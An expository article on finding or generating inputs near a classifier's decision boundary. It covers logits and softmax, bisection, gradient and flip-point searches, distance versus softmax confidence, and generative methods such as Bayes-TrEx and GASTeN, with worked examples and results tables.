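# Generating inputs that a classifier scores near one half: finding decision boundaries, expert review and the limits of softmax as uncertainty

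## Classifier outputs and what it means to score one half

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a table row or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers do this in two steps. *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists by Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), describes them as a function that gives every class a probability, followed by a rule that picks the class with the largest one. The second step discards the probabilities, so a photograph with probability 0.99 for "dog" and another with 0.51 are both labelled "dog", though a slight change to the second photograph could change its label to "cat".

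A near-half input is one whose two highest class probabilities are both close to 0.5. Researchers choose what range counts as close, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and a count of near-half inputs means little unless they state that range.

Researchers look for these inputs, or build them, for three purposes. The first is to study the model itself. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, generate them to measure how convoluted the border between two classes is in a trained network. The second is to find out whether people, lay or specialist, also disagree about the inputs that the classifier scores near one half. The third is to get useful labels. In active learning, the learning program chooses which examples a person should label. Its simplest strategy is uncertainty sampling, which selects the inputs the current model is least sure about. With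 two classes, these are the inputs whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5 (Settles, 2010, *Active Learning Literature Survey*).

### From a raw score to a probability

Before there is a probability there is a raw score, the logit. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, introduce it through logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. The model multiplies each feature $x_i$ of the input by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b$ called the bias:

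$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The logit $z$ can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At $z = 0$ the exponential equals 1, so the sigmoid equals one half. A positive logit gives more than half and a negative one less. Inverting the sigmoid gives $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of zero means even odds. A deep network computes its logit in a far more complicated way than a weighted sum, but then applies the same sigmoid.

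The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the preferred class changes. With two classes that is the set where the probability is one half, or equally where the logit is zero. (Jurafsky and Martin use the name for the number 0.5 itself. For anyone searching for inputs, the set is the more useful sense.)

### An example with two features

Jurafsky and Martin's running example is a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive. It has six features, of which two are enough to draw a boundary: $x_1$, the number of positive words in the review, with weight 2.5, and $x_2$, the number of negative words, with weight −5.0. The bias is 0.1. The probability that the review is positive is then

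$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(2.5x_1 - 5.0x_2 + 0.1)$$

Setting the logit to zero gives $x_2 = 0.5x_1 + 0.02$, a straight line in the plane of the two counts. The output is exactly 0.5 on this line. The classifier predicts "positive" below it, where positive words are more than about twice as common as negative ones.

| Positive words | Negative words | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
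| 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 2 | −2.4 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

No review can fall exactly on this line, because word counts are whole numbers. The logit moves in steps of 2.5 and comes no closer to zero than 0.1. The only reviews that score between 0.4 and 0.6 are those with exactly twice as many positive words as negative ones, including a review with no opinion words. The last two rows of the table show that the classifier gives the same score to a review full of conflicting evidence and a review with no evidence at all.

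The position of the boundary also doesn't determine the width of the band around it, so two classifiers can give every input the same label but score different inputs near one half. Multiplying both weights and the bias by ten leaves the boundary in place, because a logit of zero stays zero. But the review with two positive words and one negative now has a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73, well outside the band.

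### More than two classes

With several classes the model produces one logit per class, and the softmax function turns the list into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{z_1}$ gives $p_1 = 1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$, which is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

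With more than two classes, the top two can tie below one half. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with six logits, 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, in which the fifth class receives a probability of 0.74. Raising the fourth logit from 1.2 to 3.2 makes the fourth and fifth classes tie at 0.45 each, because the other four classes share the remaining tenth of the probability. If a classifier has only three classes and they all tie, each receives one third.

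A probability of 0.5 also does not guarantee a tie. If one of ten classes has probability 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally, each has about 0.056. The leading class is then nine times as probable as any other, a lead of 2.2 in logits, and the classifier is not close to changing its answer. A definition of the boundary therefore has to include the runner-up. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, define the boundary between two classes as the inputs where their probabilities are equal and no other class has a higher one. Karimi and colleagues' definition requires only that the two probabilities be equal. Read literally, it would put an input with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 on the boundary between the two less probable classes, even though the classifier's decision does not change there.

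*BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) searches for inputs that produce a chosen set of probabilities. For an ambiguous input, the two chosen classes must have equal probabilities, and the smaller of the two must exceed the probability of every other class by 0.5. Only a probability of 0.5 for each chosen class and zero for the rest meets both conditions exactly.

Entropy is a common summary of how spread out the probabilities are. Measured in bits, it is

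$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With two classes, the entropy becomes $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Its slope is $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is positive when $p$ is below one half, zero at one half and negative above it, so the entropy peaks at one bit when $p$ is one half. The curve is rather flat near the peak. The entropy is still 0.97 bits when $p$ is 0.4 or 0.6, but only 0.47 bits when $p$ is 0.9.

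Settles compares entropy with two other measures of uncertainty. One is the shortfall of the top probability from 1, and the other is the gap between the top two probabilities. For two classes all three pick out the same input, the one nearest 0.5. For ten classes they disagree:

| Probabilities over ten classes | Tie for first place? | Shortfall of top class from 1 | Gap between top two | Entropy (bits) |
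|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, eight at 0 | yes | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, nine at 0.056 | no | 0.50 | 0.44 | 2.58 |
| three at 0.333, seven at 0 | yes | 0.67 | 0 | 1.58 |
| ten at 0.1 | yes | 0.90 | 0 | 3.32 |

The second row has more than twice the entropy of the first, although only the first is on a boundary, and the shortfall is the same for both. Of the three measures, only the gap is zero exactly when classes tie for first place. With many classes, searching for the most uncertain inputs can therefore return quite different inputs from searching for the decision boundary.

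### The model's boundary and the true boundary

The film reviews also show that the boundary depends on the model. Jurafsky and Martin's sample review contains three positive and two negative words. The same review scores 0.08 when the model uses only those two counts and 0.70 when it uses all six features.

In principle, the data determine $\eta(x)$, the fraction of cases looking exactly like input $x$ that belong to class 1. Panahi and colleagues distinguish the learned boundary, where the model's output is one half, from the Bayes boundary, where $\eta(x)$ is one half. The Bayes boundary is the true boundary between the classes.

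Training pulls the learned boundary towards the true one. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. At an input where a fraction $\eta$ of cases belongs to class 1, a model that outputs $p$ pays on average

$$-\eta\ln p - (1-\eta)\ln(1-p)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $p = \eta$. A model with unlimited data, enough flexibility and perfect optimisation would therefore output the true fraction everywhere, and the two boundaries would coincide.

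Real models lack these advantages, and Settles gives a toy example that shows the difference. Two classes form round clouds of points in a plane, centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, the true boundary is the vertical line through zero, which would classify about 98% of points correctly. Settles fitted a logistic regression to 30 randomly chosen points, and the resulting line classified only 70% correctly.

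A badly fitted classifier can place its decision boundary where inputs are hardly ambiguous. For clouds of this shape, Panahi and colleagues' formula gives the true fraction as $\eta = \sigma(4r)$, where $r$ is the distance to the right of the true line. If the fitted line passes through a point one unit to the right of the true line, the model outputs 0.5 there, although the true fraction is $\sigma(4)$, or about 98%.

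The true fraction may not be well defined for artificial inputs, because it describes a population of cases and an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 may resemble nothing that anyone would ever write. The model still has a boundary among such images, but there may not be a real boundary between the classes there.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that half of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.5 belong to the class. Even highly accurate models often give unreliable probabilities, according to *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting such probabilities after training.

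Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains even with unlimited data, because the input does not determine the label. On the vertical line between Settles's two clouds, the probability of each label would stay at one half however many more points of the same kind were collected. Measuring an extra feature might change it, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out more generally for such cases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Someone who knew the exact label frequencies at an input would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if each label occurred half the time.

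### Picking inputs from a pool and making new ones

The obvious way to find near-half inputs, called pool selection, is to run the classifier over an existing collection and keep whatever scores close to 0.5. This takes little effort and returns only real items, but the collection may contain few such inputs. In Settles's toy data, the true fraction lies between 0.4 and 0.6 only in a strip 0.2 units wide, which contains about 1% of the points, or roughly four of the 400. Exact ties are even rarer because they occur only on a line, which has no width.

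Booth and colleagues looked for ambiguous items in several test sets for image classifiers and found that these sets can be just as sparse. One reason is that the classes are well separated. Another is that an overconfident model pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1, which may leave very few inputs with scores near one half, whether or not the cases themselves are clear.

A learner can instead construct inputs and ask for their labels. These requests are called membership queries. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, start with a simple case in which a number between 0 and 1 belongs to class 1 if it exceeds an unknown threshold. Random labelled numbers seldom fall near the threshold, so locating it to within 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand of them. A learner that chooses its own numbers needs only ten queries, because each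 one can halve the interval that contains the threshold.

On a line, a learner limited to a large pool does nearly as well as one that can ask about any point, because the pool contains a number close to every halving point. This no longer holds in two dimensions. Wang and Dughmi describe a pool of points arranged along a convex curve, where a straight line can separate any single point from all the others. If only one point is positive, a learner restricted to the pool may have to ask about nearly every point before finding it, while a learner that can also ask about points off the curve can locate the line by something like repeated halving. Their result assumes that labels have no noise and that every question gets an answer, however odd the input.

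That last assumption fails when the answers come from people. Settles describes how Baum and Lang made an early attempt to train a handwriting classifier on images that the learner had generated. Many of the images were unrecognisable hybrids of several characters, so the human labellers could not label them meaningfully.

Karimi and colleagues therefore require a generated borderline input to have class probabilities as close as possible and to resemble real data. The resemblance matters even when no person will see the input. A network learns its regions from its training examples, and in the space of possible images (784 pixel values for even a small greyscale digit), most of the boundary lies where no realistic input will fall. Booth and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that separates corgis from loaves of bread. One can adjust an arbitrary image until the two classes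 tie at 0.5, but the result reveals little about how the classifier treats the images it will be used on.

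## Searching the input space directly for the boundary

### Bisection between two inputs

The simplest search starts from two inputs that the classifier labels differently. If the logit varies continuously along the straight line between them, it must equal zero somewhere on that line. Bisection tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats.

We return to the film-review classifier with two features and allow word counts to be fractions. Review A has four positive words and no negative ones, which gives a logit of 10.1. Review B has one negative word and no positive ones, which gives −4.9. At a fraction $t$ of the way from A to B, the logit is $10.1 - 15t$.

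| Halving | Midpoint $t$ | Logit | Probability of "positive" | The crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1.15 | 0.24 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.67 | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.625 and 0.6875 |
| 10 | 0.67285 | 0.007 | 0.502 | 0.67285 and 0.67383 |

Ten halvings locate the crossing to within 1/1024 of the segment's length. They require twelve runs of the classifier, two for the ends and ten for the midpoints. Unlike the ten queries in Wang and Dughmi's threshold example, these runs need no labels, because the search uses only the model's predictions.

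A short interval does not guarantee a probability near one half. If a steep network's logit changed at a rate of 1,000 per segment length around the crossing, the last interval would still span almost one logit, and one end could score 0.73. It is safer to keep halving the interval until the probability falls inside the chosen band.

Bisection needs only the predicted label, so it also works on a classifier that doesn't output probabilities. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) covers this case for two-dimensional inputs, including classifiers that can give different answers to the same query. Such a classifier has no sharp boundary, so the method only locates the boundary to within a small neighbourhood. It also looks for points that span the whole boundary, because one point gives little information about the rest.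 *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) collects many points by pairing correctly classified examples of one class with those of the other and bisecting every pair. A hundred examples per class give 10,000 pairs, so ten halvings each would take about 100,000 runs of the classifier.

Each bisection finds one crossing, even if the line has several. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, plotted a network's output along lines between photographs of ships and planes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. Most lines from a ship to a plane crossed the boundary once, but some crossed it several times. They also drew lines between pairs of correctly classified ships, and 11% of those lines left the "ship" region. Bisection would miss these crossings because both ends have the same label.

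### Gradient search and saturation

A gradient search needs only one starting input. The gradient $\nabla z$ lists how fast the logit changes with each feature. The search picks a penalty that is smallest on the boundary, moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. An obvious penalty is $(p-0.5)^2$. The derivative of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, so the chain rule gives

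$$\nabla (p-0.5)^2 = 2(p-0.5)\,p(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

At a logit of 10, $p$ is 0.99995 and the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.000045. The output is saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that changing the logit hardly changes it. The penalty is near its maximum but almost flat, so the search barely moves.

Squaring the logit instead gives

$$\nabla z^2 = 2z\,\nabla z$$

which at a logit of 10 is $20\,\nabla z$, about 440,000 times as long as the other gradient. It has no saturating factor, and it shrinks as the logit approaches zero, which is where the search ought to slow down.

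For Review A, with each step equal to 0.01 times the gradient, minimizing the squared logit lowers the logit from 10.1 to 3.8, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so four steps bring the probability to 0.55. Minimizing the squared probability gap takes about 78,000 steps to bring it down to 0.6. Both searches move in the same direction, so rescaling the steps would help unless the probability rounds to exactly 1, which happens in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic once the logit exceeds about 17. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and rescaling it has no effect.

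Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, ran into this problem when they searched along the gradient of the training penalty, which also fades when the output saturates. In networks trained well past the best test performance, points away from the boundary increasingly had tiny gradients, and many came out as zero. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) argues that softmax probabilities saturate quickly away from the boundary and lose information that the logits retain.

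With several classes, the equivalent penalty is the squared difference between the two largest logits. The search can still stall, because the logit's own gradient can vanish where the network's internal units are saturated. The search also stops wherever it first meets the boundary, which may be far from the boundary point closest to the starting input.

### The closest flip point

Finding the nearest crossing is a problem in constrained optimisation. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any input on the boundary between two classes a flip point. The closest flip point to an input $x$ is the solution $\hat{x}$ of

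$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x}-x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(\hat{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With more classes, the constraint is that the two chosen classes tie for first place.

The problem can include further constraints. Pixel values must stay between their minimum and maximum. If a table codes occupation as a set of yes/no columns, exactly one must be "yes". A user can also freeze some features.

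For review A, the closest flip point has 3.19 positive and 1.62 negative words and is 1.81 away, compared with 2.78 for the point that bisection found. If only the negative words may change, the flip point has 2.02 of them. Changing only the positive words would require −0.04 of them, so no such flip point exists if counts can't be negative.

For a deep network, finding the closest boundary point is a non-convex problem, so a solver may return a point that is closer to $x$ than nearby boundary points but not the closest overall. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used standard solvers, with a fallback for hard cases. The fallback first shifts the constants in the last layer so that $x$ itself lies on the boundary, and widens the activation functions to keep the gradients from vanishing. It then restores the original network in up to ten stages, starting the search at each stage from the previous flip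 point. In their study of ships and planes, different solvers almost always reached the same point, which is reassuring but does not prove that the point is the closest.

On a 2017 laptop, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed a flip point in under a second for images and for tumour measurements, and in about five seconds for census records, which mix continuous and discrete features.

In their tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network classified an 8 as a 3 with a softmax score of 98%, but the image's flip point towards 8 was only 0.16 away. The next nearest, towards 5, was at 0.56, and the farthest, towards 4, was at 2.16. (Distances are measured in the space of the 100 numbers they used to summarise each image.) For every misclassified digit close to a boundary, the flip point towards the correct digit was the nearest or tied for nearest.

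In the census data, the classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One high earner's closest flip point changed weekly working hours from 60 to 59.8, employment from the private sector to state government, and race from "White" to "Asian-Pacific Islander", along with small changes in three other entries. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary took this as a reason to question the influence of race on the model.

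Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) developed the restricted searches further in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*. When only one continuous feature may change, the problem reduces to bisection along that feature. They applied the restricted searches to a credit-risk model with 20 features and an applicant it rated a bad risk. Changing any single feature could not flip the rating, and only 29 of the 190 pairs of features could. Each flip point took a few milliseconds to compute, so a lender could generate such a report while the applicant waits.

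Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) still use this kind of formulation in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They search for a minimal change that makes a CIFAR-10 image change class, then for a minimal change at right angles to the first, and so on for fifty directions per image. They then use bisection to find the boundary in random directions between those fifty.

### Distance to the boundary and why probability is a poor guide to it

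An approximate distance takes only one gradient. Close to $x$, the logit is nearly linear:

$$z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + \nabla z(x)\cdot\delta$$

On the boundary the left side is zero, so the step $\delta$ must satisfy $\nabla z(x)\cdot\delta = -z(x)$. A step of a given length changes a linear function most when it runs along the gradient. The shortest step that reaches the boundary therefore has length

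$$d(x) \approx \frac{|z(x)|}{\|\nabla z(x)\|}$$

For review A, the gradient is (2.5, −5), which has length 5.59, so the distance is 10.1 / 5.59 = 1.81. The formula is exact here because the classifier is linear.

In a linear classifier, the logit's gradient is the same everywhere, so two inputs with equal probability are equally far from the boundary. The same holds for the true probabilities in Panahi and colleagues' formula for two round clouds. Even then, probability is an uneven measure of distance because it changes fastest at the boundary. In Settles's example, it changes about 14 times more slowly one unit away.

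A deep network's gradient varies between inputs, so two inputs with the same score can be at different distances from the boundary. Two inputs with a logit of 4.6 both score 0.99, but if their gradients have lengths 46 and 0.46, the formula gives estimated distances of 0.1 and 10. Multiplying all logits by ten changes the probabilities but not these distances, because the factor cancels.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) derives a version for several classes that keeps the error term. Along a chosen direction, the boundary between the predicted class $y$ and a rival $i$ lies at distance

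$$\epsilon = \frac{(z_y - z_i) + (R_y - R_i)}{g_i - g_y}$$

where $g_i$ and $g_y$ are the rates at which the two logits change along that direction at the start, and the $R$ terms are the parts of the change that a straight-line approximation misses. Leaving out the $R$ terms gives the first-order estimate.

Those terms can be large. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network for ships and planes, a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. The output was evidently much steeper at the image than on average between the image and the boundary. The direction of the gradient was more useful than the estimated distance. When they followed it until the label changed, they travelled on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of the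 images, however, that line left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) adapts this procedure into a fast check for likely errors. It computes one gradient, doubles the step until the label changes, and then bisects, using 25 forward runs in total. A faster version uses the linear formula and needs two forward runs. On CIFAR-10, the bisecting version processed 60 images per second and the linear version 825, compared with 952 for reading the softmax score.

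Softmax scores can mislead as measures of distance to the decision boundary. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's MNIST networks, more than 73% of the mistakes had softmax scores of at least 80%, although almost all mistakes lay close to a boundary. In a test on breast-tumour data, the average softmax score was above 99% for both correct and wrong predictions, but the average distance to the closest flip point was 0.103 for the correct ones and 0.022 for the wrong ones. The gap is large, but the test set held only about 114 cases, and the network misclassified about six of them.

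A census record in Yousefzadeh's later work shows how saturation can hide an effect. The model gave a 25-year-old Black man a probability of 0.9989 of earning $50,000 or less, and changing his recorded race changed that probability by at most 0.0007. But with his education held at 11th grade, the closest flip point was at age 41.9 if he was Black and 32.4 if he was Asian.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary go too far in concluding from such results that softmax cannot identify mistakes. They point out that the scores of correct and wrong MNIST predictions cover almost the same range, but most correct predictions could still score much higher than most wrong ones. Later comparisons are mixed. Yan and Weng measured how often a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random error, where guessing would give 0.5. On CIFAR-10, distance reached 0.959 and softmax 0.937 on the same network. On ImageNet,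 a much larger image collection, softmax reached 0.868 and distance 0.847.

Two papers from 2026 favour softmax on ordinary data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, checked whether predictions survive mild changes such as a slight rotation or blur. For one family of networks, this check averaged 0.819 and the top softmax probability averaged 0.876 on the same measure. Softmax also averaged higher in the other families. They prove that a change can flip a label only if the gap between the top two logits is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the change in the logits. The images that flipped in their data mostly had small gaps, and softmax had already ranked them as doubtful. *TriScore* (2026) finds much the same for a score that probes the boundary more directly than rotation and blur, which do not measure the distance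 to the nearest boundary. Once its overlap with softmax was removed, the score was close to guessing at spotting errors on clean data.

Softmax scores can therefore rank predictions fairly well by their risk of error but still be a poor measure of how far an input would have to move to change class.

### Inputs that nobody would meet

Direct search on images is in one sense too successful, because it finds a boundary near almost every image. Paiton and colleagues examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy. Changing each image by a length of 0.25 in the nearest direction they found cut accuracy to 2%, and the same change in the tenth direction cut it to 10%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of that length, spread evenly, shifts each number by about one of the 255 steps of brightness. In all fifty directions per image, the change needed to reach the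 boundary was too small for a viewer to notice. Training the network on such altered images helped somewhat, but the necessary changes still became noticeable only from about the twentieth direction.

Much of this is due to the number of pixels. Suppose the logit has a slope of 1, up or down, in each of the 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by one brightness step, 1/255, in the direction that moves the logit toward the boundary then changes the logit by 3,072/255, or about 12. That is enough to move a near-certain prediction across the boundary without visibly changing any single pixel.

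Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples when they cross the boundary. An input that lies on the boundary scores one half, but a person sees an ordinary picture. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary show a ship that their network classified as a plane next to its closest flip point, and the two are hard to tell apart. Asking a specialist whether the second picture is ambiguous would be pointless, because they would see the same ship.

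Searches that start from other points, such as random noise or the midpoint between two photographs, fail more visibly. Limiting pixel values does not help, because noise and blended photographs also satisfy those limits.

Tabular data has the same problem. Yousefzadeh examined a model that predicts whether credit-card clients will default, with 82% accuracy on test data. For one client with a current bill of $3,913, lowering the bill alone would change the prediction once it reached −$2,310,000. The training data contained no bills like this, so the model had not learned that a client who owes nothing cannot default. The flip point exposed a flaw in the model, but no real client would have such a bill.

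*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) adopts Riccio and Tonella's definition of an invalid test input as one that human experts cannot confidently recognise and label. This rules out noise, but it also rules out a real handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, which is the kind of input a search for borderline cases is meant to find. For such a search, it makes more sense to ask whether an expert accepts the input as a real case than whether the expert can label it.

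Automatic measures of naturalness have a different weakness, because they can miss adversarial changes. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) scores generated images by their perceptual difference from the originals, with lower scores counting as more natural. DeepHunter, a tool that alters existing images, had the worst score in one comparison, probably because its pixel changes were visible, but the best on CIFAR-10. Such a measure penalises visible noise but gives an almost perfect score to an imperceptible change, so it does not distinguish a useful borderline image from an adversarial one.

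Unlike DeepDIG, Karimi and colleagues' method, direct search does not require inputs to be realistic. The usual way to add this requirement is to search among the outputs of a generative model, but this does not guarantee realism. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), human assessors accepted 44% of the generated digits at one setting and 80% at the best one.

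## Searching with a generative model so that the inputs look real

A generative model trained on real images provides a generator $g$, a function that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image. The classifier's output for that image is $f(g(z))$, so a search for the decision boundary can adjust the code instead of the pixels. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) compares the two approaches on handwritten digits. Averaging the pixels of two digits superimposes them, while averaging their latent codes tends to give a single digit of intermediate shape.

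Most of this work uses one of three kinds of generator. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses an image into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. VAEs tend to produce blurrier images than GANs and diffusion models do.

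Searching over codes does not by itself keep the images realistic. VAEs and GANs usually draw their codes from a standard normal distribution, so the generator has had little or no training on codes far from zero, and the images it makes from them may not resemble the data. A search that only minimises the gap between two classes' scores can easily reach such codes.

### Sampling from a fixed generator

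Bayes-TrEx, the method of Booth and colleagues, weighs how typical a code is against how close its image comes to a tie. It leaves the generator and the classifier unchanged and draws codes from

$$p(z \mid \text{tie}) \propto p(z)\,p(\text{tie} \mid z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the density from which the generator normally draws its codes, and the other factor is 1 for an exact tie and 0 otherwise. As in Settles's toy data, a random search would never hit an exact tie, and because the factor is 0 everywhere else, it could not guide the search toward one.

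Booth and colleagues therefore widen the target. They treat the two conditions for an ambiguous image (equal probabilities, and a lead of 0.5 over every other class) as measurements with normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The logarithm of the density becomes

$$\ln p(z \mid \text{tie}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - \frac{(p_i-p_j)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(m-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

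where $m = \min(p_i,p_j) - \max_{k \neq i,j} p_k$ is the lead of the weaker chosen class over the strongest of the others. They set $\sigma$ to 0.05, which makes each penalty 200 times a squared error. For equally typical codes, a split of 0.55 to 0.45 then has 8% of the weight of an exact tie, and a split of 0.6 to 0.4 has only about 0.005%.

Booth and colleagues draw the codes by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In its simplest form, the sampler proposes a small random move from the current code. It always accepts a move that raises the density, and accepts any other move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. Over many steps the chain visits codes in proportion to their density, so it returns a range of borderline images and not just the nearest one. For digits and clothing, they used a faster variant, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient through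 the classifier and the generator. They stopped each run after 2,000 samples as a compromise with computing time, since no general test can show when a chain has run long enough.

With a VAE whose codes have five numbers, the images Bayes-TrEx found for the digits 1 and 7 scored 0.49 on average for each class, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. It also found images near parts of the decision boundary where the test data have few or no examples. Of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, only 12 had two classes scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, and they covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. Bayes-TrEx found examples for 38 pairs, but none for some dissimilar pairs, such as 0 and 7. In Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, 162 of 10,000 test items had two classes scoring in that range. They covered 12 pairs, while Bayes-TrEx covered 28. Booth and colleagues note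 that a person could easily classify some of the images Bayes-TrEx found.

The choice of generator matters a great deal. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a standard image network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the real data. On digits, the VAE had an FID of 72 and the GAN 12, so the GAN imitated real digits much better. Yet Booth and colleagues only rarely managed to sample an ambiguous image with the GAN. Some of the 38 pairs may therefore be ambiguous because of blur that real digits don't have.

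They considered two explanations for the GAN's failures. Either MCMC works badly in a GAN's latent space, or the classifier is rarely ambiguous about sharp, realistic images. To decide between them, they trained a second classifier to give each image a probability of 0.5 for its own digit and 0.5 for the next digit, with 0 following 9. Sampling with the same GAN then succeeded for all ten neighbouring pairs, so they concluded that the classifier was the cause.

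The control is less decisive than that, because it shows that MCMC can work with this GAN but not that it could find a thin layer of ties. With the altered classifier, every ordinary 0 counts as a tie between 0 and 1, so roughly a tenth of the GAN's output satisfies the target and the sampler can find it easily. With a normal classifier, ties must still exist among the GAN's images, because the top class has to change somewhere as a code moves continuously from a 4 to a 9, but they may occupy a very thin layer. The penalties also act on probabilities, so their gradients fade where a normal classifier is saturated. The altered classifier avoids this problem on 0s because it outputs 0.5 for them. The test set is better evidence for Booth and colleagues' conclusion, because its 10,000 digits are sharp, real images and the classifier scored only 12 of them as near-ties.

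Bayes-TrEx also found no ambiguous images in CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. The CLEVR classifier was only about 60% accurate, so Booth and colleagues suspect it was overconfident.

### Training the generator against the classifier

A different approach is to change the generator so that borderline images become its normal output. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, in *GASTeNv2*, build on an earlier system, GASTeN, by Cunha and colleagues. GASTeN first trains an ordinary GAN on two classes for a few passes through the data. It then continues the training with an extra term in the generator's loss:

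$$L_G = L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\,\bigl|C(G(z)) - 0.5\bigr|$$

$L_{\text{GAN}}$ is low when the discriminator classifies the image as real. $C(G(z))$ is the classifier's probability for one of the two classes, and its distance from 0.5 is the confusion distance. The weight $\alpha$ controls the trade-off between realism and ambiguity.

GASTeNv2 restores two convolutional layers that GASTeN had replaced, and also tries a new term, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density centred on 0.5:

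$$L_G = L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(C(G(z))-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

Teixeira and colleagues present the variance $\sigma^2$ as an adjustable tolerance around one half and as the main advantage of this loss. But for a fixed variance, the logarithm is a constant and has no effect on training. The remaining term is the squared distance from 0.5 multiplied by $\alpha/2\sigma^2$, so only the ratio of the weight $\alpha$ to the variance matters. They tried weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with variances of 0.005 and 0.01. A weight of 0.5 with the smaller variance gives the same loss, up to a constant, as a weight of 1 with the larger. The real change is that the distance is squared, which makes the pull toward the boundary strongest for images far from it and very weak for images close to it.

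They tested the versions on MNIST's 5s and 3s, with three small classifiers of increasing accuracy. For each combination they generated 10,000 images and counted those that scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The numbers are averages over three runs.

| Version | Classifier accuracy | FID, all images | Images between 0.4 and 0.6 | FID of those images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASTeN | 91.9% | 5.8 | 2,620 | 9.2 |
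| GASTeN | 94.4% | 7.8 | 2,021 | too few to compute |
| GASTeN | 96.3% | 11.8 | 1,579 | too few to compute |
| New layers, old loss | 91.9% | 20.5 | 6,756 | 20.1 |
| New layers, old loss | 94.4% | 20.7 | 4,777 | 20.4 |
| New layers, old loss | 96.3% | 24.7 | 4,595 | 24.1 |
| New layers, Gaussian loss | 91.9% | 26.6 | 6,613 | 26.1 |
| New layers, Gaussian loss | 94.4% | 28.6 | 5,482 | 28.6 |
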